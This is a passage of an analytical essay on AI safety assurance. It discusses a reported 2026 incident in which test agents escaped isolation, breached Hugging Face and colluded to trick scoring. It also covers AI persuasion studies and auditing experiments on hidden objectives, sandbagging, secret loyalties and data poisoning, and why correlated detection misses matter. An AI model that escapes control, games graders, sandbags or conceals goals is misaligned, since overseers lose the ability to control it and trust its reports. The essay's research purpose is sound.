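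Closures often don't fail independently. If they can fail only through a single configuration error that opens all 20 routes at once, the chance that at least one route is open is only 2%. If no two closures ever fail together, that chance is 40%.

These figures don't include any route that the engineers failed to list. If there is a separate 30% chance that such a route exists and is open, the overall risk in the independent case rises from 33% to about 53%. Closing all 20 known routes would still leave a 30% risk, and testing them gives no information about that number. Ordinary software might never come across the unlisted route, but an agent that is good at finding security flaws probably would if it had a reason to look.

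In July 2026, agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing its models' cybersecurity skills under reduced safeguards, and that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

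METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments shared an unauthorised channel and spent days working together to trick the test's scoring system. A safety argument that considered each agent alone would have missed what they could do as a group.

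Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The outside investigation can't show how long this had been going on, because OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes.

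OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's released products would have detected the agents' conduct as unsafe. That may be true, but they would have done so by monitoring what the agents did, without making the isolation any stronger.

### Skills that the tests do not bring out

An inability argument can fail even without any dishonesty in the testing, because a system may be able to do more than its testers got it to do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who let it try 20 times have an 82% chance of seeing no success. If the model then makes 500 attempts in deployment, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

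Better prompts, more time and new tools can also raise the success rate itself. O'Brien and colleagues say their attempts to restore the filtered knowledge give only a lower bound on what a more skilled attacker could achieve. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, for example by requiring the system to fail at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. But they have to guess how large the margin should be, and a model with a concealed goal might fail the easier tasks on purpose.

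### Influence through text alone

A system can cause harm without escaping its isolated environment if people read its answers and act on them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

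In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for a chat with Claude Opus 4.6.

Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers found no lasting effect on donations. Someone who wants a single decision, such as an approval, may not need the effect to last.

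Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This is a problem for any plan in which people supervise an isolated system mainly by reading its explanations.

The experiments make it hard to argue that a system is harmless because it can only produce text, but they don't show that an AI system could talk its supervisors into releasing it. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers discussing topics on which they had little at stake. An engineer with a written rule against opening a network connection is in a very different position.

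*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that arguments that a system is unable to manipulate people will probably fail for future systems, and that control arguments become hard to justify once a system is about as capable as human experts. Developers would then have to show that the system won't manipulate people even though it could, which again raises the question of its goals.

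### What a limit costs

A limit can hold even if nobody understands the system's motives. An engineer can check that a computer has no network hardware, and can sometimes prove that a limit holds, as with the gateway. This is an advantage over methods that depend on reading or predicting goals, and it makes limits especially attractive while those methods are weak.

The main objection is that the limits that hold best also reduce usefulness the most. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before each one, as the debaters did. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words almost instantly. With it, the system's lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, but the limit removed only about 30% of the system's effect on opinions. At the slower rate, about 36 words a minute, an assistant would need more than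 four and a half hours to write a 10,000-word document.

Limiting capability doesn't always make a model much less useful. The filtered models in these experiments lost little ability outside the filtered subject, and few customers need to know about biological weapons. But many customers want an agent that can write programs, search the web and use their accounts, and a misaligned agent would need those same abilities to do harm.

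For models with private weights, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could filter out dangerous knowledge and then let only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. Doctors and researchers would lose less than with filtering alone, but developers would have to guard this new route to the knowledge.

### The seven cases behind a limit

Limits are most useful against a concealed goal, because they can work even if no one discovers the goal. A model that intends to copy itself to an outside server can't do so without a route to one. But such a model has a reason to search for a route, hide its skills in tests and influence the people who supervise it.

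Restricted access can also reduce the damage from a misgeneralised goal. If an assistant has learned to satisfy whoever is typing, a fraudster who uses it can obtain only the records that the assistant can open.

Isolation does little against penalty-avoiding reward seeking, because an agent can fake its results without leaving its environment. Developers can keep the grader's files out of its reach, which removes one way to cheat. Planted behaviour may not require an escape either. The programming model that writes security holes can do damage through code that customers request and install themselves. A filter that removes dangerous subjects from training data probably wouldn't catch the examples that taught the model to write those holes, since they would look like ordinary programming.

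Limiting an agent's capability also misses a wrong specification when the fault lies in the task the agent is permitted to do. The ticket agent can close tickets without helping anyone, and it needs access only to the ticket system to do so.

Changes to the system around a model can defeat a limit on its capability, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, a model trained on filtered data can find the removed information if developers connect it to a search engine. Developers therefore have to check the limit again whenever someone adds a tool, a memory or a connection to another agent.

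Capability limits are most vulnerable to an unexpected capability, because their safety depends on the system being unable to do something. The developers whose model reached the internet through its update server may have closed every route on their list, which didn't include the update server.

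## What was found when several methods were tried on the same hidden behaviours?

Most of the failures described so far come from separate experiments. Researchers tested probes on one set of models, data filters on another and verifiers on small image classifiers. If two methods each miss half the failures in their own experiments, nobody can tell whether together they would miss a quarter of all failures, half of them or none. To find out, researchers have to apply both methods to the same models and know which behaviours are hidden in each one.

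Researchers can tell when a method has missed a behaviour if that behaviour was deliberately implanted, because the people who trained the model know what it is. If investigators who weren't told about the behaviour don't name it, they have missed it. With an ordinary model, finding nothing might only mean that there was nothing to find.

### Two contests between human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams compete to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of automated graders. One of the models in the J-lens experiments also secretly exploited such biases. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and trick prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with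 the model, and it failed.

The result favours non-behavioural evidence, but the winning teams had both the weights and the data, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Only one team worked without either, and a different team with the same limits might have done better.

AI agents can repeat such a contest many times. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an agent chat, interpretability and data-search tools and had it audit the same model. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and it often stuck to an early guess. Interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were key to the successful runs. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent and someone could always recognise a correct answer, four runs would reach 43%, because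 $1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$. So either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step missed some correct answers.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of concealment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones. Methods that used only the models' answers failed, because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. The second team could also examine the models' internals and train them further, but it still couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models.

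Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought the sandbagging models back to their full level of performance. But some of the honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is less of a problem for a developer making an inability argument, who only needs to know what the model can do.

### Fifty-six models and twelve extra tools

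In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, one invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and one fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect.

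The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. "Demonstration-trained" models learned from 3,000 chats that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. "Document-trained" models learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which people had observed the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, in two ways. The milder training used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The stricter training also penalised confessions, and its models confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways to implant them and two ways to train against confessions gave 56 models.

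An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of them. It could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool:

- Five tools used the model's internals. They were a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" that describes activations in sentences, a "logit lens" that converts activations into likely next words, and two forms of steering, which push the activations in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty.
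- Seven tools used only prompts and answers. The agent could write the beginning of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a piece of plain text. Each of these came in a basic version and in a "scaffolded" version, where a helper model produced up to 100 varied prompts at once. The seventh tool gave the agent conversations recorded by Petri, a program that tests models in many set scenarios.

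After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to list ten behaviours it suspected. Another model then judged whether any of the ten was correct. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best prompting tool. Some internal tools helped on some models, but none did as well as the best prompting tools.

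The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, and in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stricter kind. On this hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The internal tools helped most on the easiest group.

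Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble. Someone who had tested only the easiest models would have trusted the tools far too much.

The scoring is also generous. A run counts as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses is right, but a real auditor would still have to rule out the wrong ones. Because the agent must always list ten suspicions, the score doesn't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

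### A bias against regulation and a preference for Anthropic

Two of the 14 behaviours show how differently the tools can perform. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. Another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The table shows how many of 16 runs succeeded on the document-trained versions with the milder secrecy training.

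| Tool added to chat | Bias against AI regulation | Favouritism towards Anthropic researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Rare successes |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 | No improvement |
| Activation oracle | 14 | No improvement |
| Scaffolded prompting | 15 | 15 |

For the model biased against regulation, the sparse autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent followed up by asking the model about AI policy until the bias became clear. Two scaffolded prompting tools did at least as well, one that writes the beginning of the model's reply and one that has the model continue plain text.

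For the model that favours Anthropic, the successful tool had the model write the user's messages. The users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The tool succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the demonstration-trained version.

The internal tools may have missed the favouritism because their readings came from 50 general questions, such as what the model's goal was. None came from a conversation the agent had chosen, so a disposition that responds only to Anthropic researchers may have been inactive. This can't be the full explanation, because the internal tools found the bias against regulation even though it too needs a particular topic.

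Another possible reason is that the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the models, including the one biased against regulation but not the one that favours Anthropic. The 14 successes with the activation oracle may therefore overstate how well it would do on a behaviour its designers had never seen.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

A run can fail even when the tool provides evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a gap between that evidence and what an agent does with it.

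The agent never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the basic version on document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. So most of the benefit came from having another model write the prompts.

Some tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

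The agent also failed to interpret good evidence. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions. It made a similar mistake with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery.

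The comparison therefore measures how well the tools worked when one small model from 2025 used them. A more capable investigator might recognise that the programming feature was important, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But if the readings contain no trace of the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, no investigator could detect it from those readings.

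### How far the misses overlap

If the internal tools and the prompting tools failed on different models, developers could catch more hidden behaviours by using both. The average success rates by training type limit how much this could help.

If two tools each performed at the group average, each would miss the hidden behaviour 48.7% of the time in the easiest group of models and 77.8% in the hardest. How often both would miss it depends on how correlated their successes are.

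| Relation between the two tools | Both miss, easiest group | Both miss, hardest group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never succeed on the same cases | 0% | 56% | 28% |
| They succeed independently within each group | 24% | 61% | 42% |
| They succeed on exactly the same cases | 49% | 78% | 63% |

If the two tools' successes were independent across both groups, with no shared effect of the training type, both would miss a behaviour 40% of the time. The small difference between 40% and 42% comes from both tools doing worse on the same group. Whether the true figure is nearer 28% or 63% depends mostly on whether both tools miss the same behaviours.

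In the hardest group, two average tools would both miss more than half the time, even if their successes never overlapped. Repeated runs could lower that rate for behaviours that an agent finds occasionally, but not for those it never finds.

The results with Petri are some evidence that tools can complement each other. In an early version of the comparison, the agent succeeded about as often overall with Petri's summaries as with chat alone, but it found different behaviours. When it interpreted the summaries correctly, it did better on behaviours that develop over several messages, such as the growing enthusiasm. A developer who ran both kinds of investigation separately would find more than with either one. Both methods are behavioural, however, so this is not evidence that internal methods find what behavioural ones miss.

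For the two behaviours in the earlier table, the internal tools found nothing that prompting had missed. They exposed the bias against regulation, which scaffolded prompting had also exposed, but missed the favouritism, which only prompting exposed. If all 14 behaviours followed this pattern, adding internal tools to the best prompting tool would catch nothing new, and the combination would still fail in the 42% of runs where the prompting tool failed. Two behaviours are too few to establish the pattern.

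### A loyalty that questions did not reveal

The prompting tools did well in AuditBench, but they can fail almost completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested seven models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. It used five fixed techniques, including direct questions and writing the beginning of the model's reply, and varied how much the auditor knew.

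The techniques found nothing, whether the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, knew to look for a secret loyalty, or even knew the condition that activated it. The researchers collected 3,150 answers across these three levels of knowledge, with no detections. All of the answers came from small sets of hand-written prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,150 independent tests.

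Once the auditor knew which politician the models were loyal to, some techniques began to detect the loyalty. The best result came from asking one of the models direct questions, which revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%). For three models trained on more diluted data, no technique did better than one in 30.

An auditor could try one politician after another, but testing 100 possible politicians under 100 possible activating conditions, with 20 automated conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician and the condition, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. An auditor would also need comparison models, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had trained a loyalty into it.

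Evidence from the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of three training data sets, which had different shares of poisoned conversations, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
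| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Two harmless conversations received the top rating each time. The share of correct alarms fell because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find, which doesn't necessarily mean the monitor got worse at recognising them. These counts are tiny, but they suggest a false alarm rate of about 2%. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. At that level, a monitor with the same false alarm rate would flag about 12,000 harmless documents for every poisoned one in the data.

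Lamerton and Roger argue that even at the lowest share, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a small data set, where a person can read every flagged conversation. But clean data would also produce flags, so a flag alone is weak evidence that the data was poisoned. An attacker could also use examples that look harmless individually, like the short answers in *Phantom Transfer*, and Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that this might defeat the monitor.

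They did not test internal methods, but they suspect that these might succeed where questions failed, because simple probes have detected an earlier kind of planted behaviour. If so, internal evidence would add something that the prompting techniques miss about the loyalty, which it did not do for the two behaviours from AuditBench.

### What an implanted behaviour can stand in for

Experiments support the suspicion that implanted behaviours are unusually easy for internal tools to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. An agent given these differences identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models.

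A goal that develops gradually during a model's main training might leave no such trace, and researchers would have no otherwise identical model without the goal for comparison. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data largely removed the traces.

Prompting tools may have an unfair advantage too. The AuditBench models learned not to confess their behaviour, but they still showed it in the right situation, even if that situation was a test. A model with a concealed goal would hold back if it suspected a test. It would be more like the sandbagging models, which defeated the methods that relied on answers alone. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about planted behaviour than about concealed goals, and the tools might rank differently on a model that behaved well whenever it noticed an auditor.

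The experiments cover few of the other failure cases. The model that exploits its graders' biases and the one that fakes programming solutions both partly resemble penalty-avoiding reward seeking. But a model that learned the wrong goal without deception has no secret that researchers could train it to keep. A wrong specification is a fault in what people asked for, so it can't be hidden in a model. None of the contests examined a model that changed after the investigation.

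Formal proofs and capability limits were not part of the comparison either, because it scored investigators on naming a behaviour and these methods are meant to prevent harm. Requiring proofs of correctness would probably have stopped the faked programming solutions in AuditBench. Cutting the models off from the internet would have stopped none of the benchmark's 14 behaviours, because a model can flatter a user, slant a summary or invent a citation in a single answer.

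## How much do several sources help when their gaps overlap?

The success rates in AuditBench left it unclear how often two tools would miss the same hidden behaviour. Software engineers met a similar problem with N-version programming, a method first proposed in 1978. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 runs, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in 100 million.

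N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because writing every program several times was expensive. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. The benefit still depends on whether separately written programs fail independently.

### The chance that both sources miss

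Let $x$ be one possible failure, such as a certain hidden goal in a certain model. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that one source of evidence misses it, and $b(x)$ the chance that another source does. Assume that once $x$ is fixed, the two misses are independent. Then

$$P(\text{both miss } x) = a(x)\,b(x)$$

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[a(x)\,b(x)] = \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[b(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

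Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all failures, weighted by how likely each one is. Multiplying the two average miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate only if the covariance is zero. The covariance is positive if both sources tend to miss the same failures, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The assumption can hold even when results vary by chance, as when an auditing agent finds a behaviour in one run and not in the next. It fails if something other than $x$ affects both sources. For example, if the same analyst interprets both results and is careless that day, both sources may miss a failure that they would normally catch.

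Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs, where $x$ is an input. If all the versions come from the same development process, $a$ and $b$ are the same function, and the covariance becomes a variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[a(x)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a)$$

This variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by people who never speak to each other will still tend to fail on the same inputs.

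*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be smaller than the variance, or negative. This is the main reason to expect more from adding a proof to an interpretability method than from adding a second interpretability method.

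### Three answers from the same miss rates

Suppose two sources each miss 10% of failures overall. If every failure is equally hard to detect, both miss 1%.

Now suppose that one tenth of failures are hard for both sources. Each source misses 91% of the hard failures and 1% of the rest, which still averages 10%. The chance that both miss is

$$0.1 \times 0.91^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.083$$

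The second source catches only about a sixth of what the first missed. More sources of the same kind add little, and it would take 25 of them to bring the joint miss rate below the 1% that two independent sources achieve.

If the hard tenths don't overlap, the result is much better. Each source then covers almost everything that is hard for the other, and the chance that both miss is

$$0.2 \times 0.91 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.002$$

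| Which failures are hard | Two sources both miss | Four sources all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None is harder than another | 1% | 0.01% |
| The same tenth for every source | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| A different tenth for each source | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |

The table assumes that developers act on any single alarm. If they waited for a majority of three sources to agree, and the same tenth of failures was hard for all three, they would miss 9.8%, hardly better than with one source. On the hard failures alone, a majority vote would do worse than one source, missing 98% instead of 91%. Eckhardt and Lee give a condition that several versions of a program must meet to be a better choice than one. Acting on any alarm lowers the miss rate to 7.5% but also produces more false alarms. If three independent sources each raised a false alarm on 5% of sound models, developers would stop about 14% of those models.

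### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests.

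They then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been run on several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, about ten times as many. On two of them, eight programs failed.

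The overlap varied greatly between pairs of programs. One Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that one of the Virginia programs failed, and on 613 others. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, but never on one that any Virginia program failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but comparing cosines can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder for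 everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Using several versions still helped. According to a later paper by Knight and Leveson, groups of three programs had an average failure rate of about 40 in a million, compared with 700 in a million for single programs. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of nearly 40.

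### The dispute over the students' programs

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. They mainly complained that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than a proper N-version process. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also thought that the problem was too small to allow much diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few.

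Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics had cited a newer UCLA experiment in which six programs shared very few identical faults, but its published results didn't show whether the programs failed on the same inputs. That is what matters, because different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, can make programs fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in the 27 programs further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

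Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA programs had less room to differ. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, while the one for the anti-missile program let the students choose their own.

The best answer to the complaint about casual methods came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The group that analysed it, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. But all these experiments used students and fairly small programs, so they don't show how much failures would overlap in a large professional project. Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it never works.

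Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. If they give different wrong answers, the disagreement is visible. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has also failed. Joseph's point is reasonable for a system that can safely shut down, but it helps little when assessing an AI model. Sources that miss a failure all leave the impression that nothing is wrong, so there is no disagreement to notice.

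### Arguments with more than one leg

Safety engineers also combine arguments. In a multi-legged argument, each leg supports the same safety claim with its own evidence and assumptions. One common pairing is a long series of tests and a proof that the software meets its specification. Engineers used two legs to support a reliability claim for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

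*Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examines how such diversity affects confidence. Their 2004 paper, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, gives an example of why one leg of an argument may not be enough. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming the tests represent real use. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, and treat the claim as unsupported whenever the assumption is false, their doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. Further testing of the same kind can never bring it below 1%.

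A second line of evidence helps most if it depends on different assumptions from the first. Two independent lines that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think real lines of evidence are unlikely to be independent. In theory, the two could give even more than 99% confidence if engineers know the weaknesses of one and design the other to avoid them.

Sources of evidence can share an assumption without anyone intending it. A proof assumes that the specification is correct, and testing assumes the same of the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. If the engineers have misunderstood what the system should do, they may put the same mistake into both.

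Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much overlapping gaps matter in a simplified model. In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and both the proof and 4,602 tests succeed. If the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is certain to be right even when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the safety claim is 0.02%. If the oracle is certain to be wrong whenever the specification is, the same evidence leaves a doubt of 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

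These are extreme assumptions. In a more moderate example, a proof alone and testing alone each leave about 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a large improvement, but 4.5% is still about three times the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

### When a successful proof lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which adding a successful leg weakens the whole argument. In one, an engineer starts 80% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Either leg alone would raise that confidence, but both together leave the engineer less confident than testing alone would.

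| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

After the tests, the engineer's doubt is only 0.04%. The proof then increases it almost ninetyfold, to 3.3%.

This happens because a successful proof may mean either that the system is good or that the specification is wrong in a way that lets bad systems pass. In this example, a system has less than a 1% chance of passing against a correct specification but always passes against an incorrect one. When the proof succeeds after the clean tests, the engineer's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong rises from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, so the 10,006 clean tests also lose much of their value.

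Suppose an AI model writes in half of its test runs that it is being tested, but a probe for test awareness detects none in any run. This result is stronger evidence that the probe is broken than that the model is unaware of the tests. If the probe failed because developers trained it on mislabelled examples, they would also have to place less trust in a second monitor built from the same examples.

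Littlewood and Wright don't claim that such reversals are common. They concede that some of the numbers in this example may not be realistic, including the near certainty that the specification is correct. They also assume for simplicity that a wrong specification lets every system pass, which may strengthen the effect. In many of their other examples, the second leg reduces doubt as expected. Still, the reversal shows that a developer can't assume that more favourable evidence always strengthens a safety case.

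### What researchers would have to measure

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) argues that assessing risk properly requires a number for how confident people are in a safety claim. Methods for calculating such numbers are still developing, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a new one. But nobody yet has the miss rates for AI that the joint-miss formula requires.

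To estimate how likely each source of evidence is to miss a failure, researchers would have to extend AuditBench's approach to all of them. AuditBench tests methods repeatedly on a collection of models whose failures are known. A single run shows only whether a method missed the failure that time.

The collection would also have to contain many different failures. By the rule of three, showing that two sources jointly miss less than 1% of failures would take about 300 different failures with no joint misses. With only 14, the number of hidden behaviours in AuditBench, finding no joint misses would show only that the joint miss rate is probably below 19%. More runs on the same 14 behaviours would not lower that bound much, because the uncertainty comes from the behaviours that aren't in the collection.

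Even a large collection could mislead if its mix of failures differs from the mix in real systems. If the failures that are hard to detect with either source in the earlier example made up half of all cases instead of a tenth, the joint miss rate would rise from 8.3% to 41%, even though neither source had changed. Such failures could become more common as models get better at concealment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out the same limitation for ordinary software, whose reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another.

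Improving the methods can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for multiple versions of a program, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If AI researchers tune all their detection methods on the same implanted-behaviour models, every method may become good at finding those behaviours, and the remaining gaps may overlap more. Keeping some models out of the tuning would let researchers check for this.

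Proofs and capability limits need somewhat different measurements because chance has little effect on which failures they miss. A proof about network connections will miss a wrong reward rule every time, so $a(x)$ is 1 for that failure. If each of two sources either always catches or always misses a given failure, their joint miss rate is the share of failures that both miss. Researchers can sometimes work out from the design which failures both will miss, but they still need data to know how common those failures are.

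### Failures without a precedent

Engineers often claim a failure rate too low to test directly by assuming that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify this assumption at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires.

The same difficulty would arise with AI monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000. If their misses were independent, one attack in a million would get past both. But if one attack in 10,000 gets past both for a shared reason, they jointly miss about 100 times as many. Researchers would need to try about 30,000 different attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing one example of the shared weakness.

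No AI system has yet been in a position to seize control with a real prospect of success, so no one has measured how often interpretability, or any other method, misses a model that would seize control given the chance. Researchers can measure miss rates on goals implanted in weaker models, but those rates apply to such a model only if its goals are about as hard to detect as the implanted ones.

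New kinds of failure can make up most of the failures that every source misses, even if they are rare. Suppose researchers measure a joint miss rate of 0.2% on known kinds of failure, but 5% of the failures that will actually occur are of new kinds. The overall joint miss rate is then about 0.2% if the sources catch all the new kinds and about 5.2% if they miss them all. Researchers can't tell from the measured rate which figure is closer to the truth, and the 5% is also a guess.

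## Do the gaps fall in the same cases?

Nobody has measured how often several sources of evidence miss the same failure in an AI system. But each source works only under certain conditions, and the table compares those conditions across the seven failure cases. The ratings are judgements made for this comparison, not measurements. For a formal proof, "can catch" means the proof rules out the harmful act, even if it doesn't reveal the cause. Limits on capability reveal nothing about the cause, so the last column rates whether they contain the harm.

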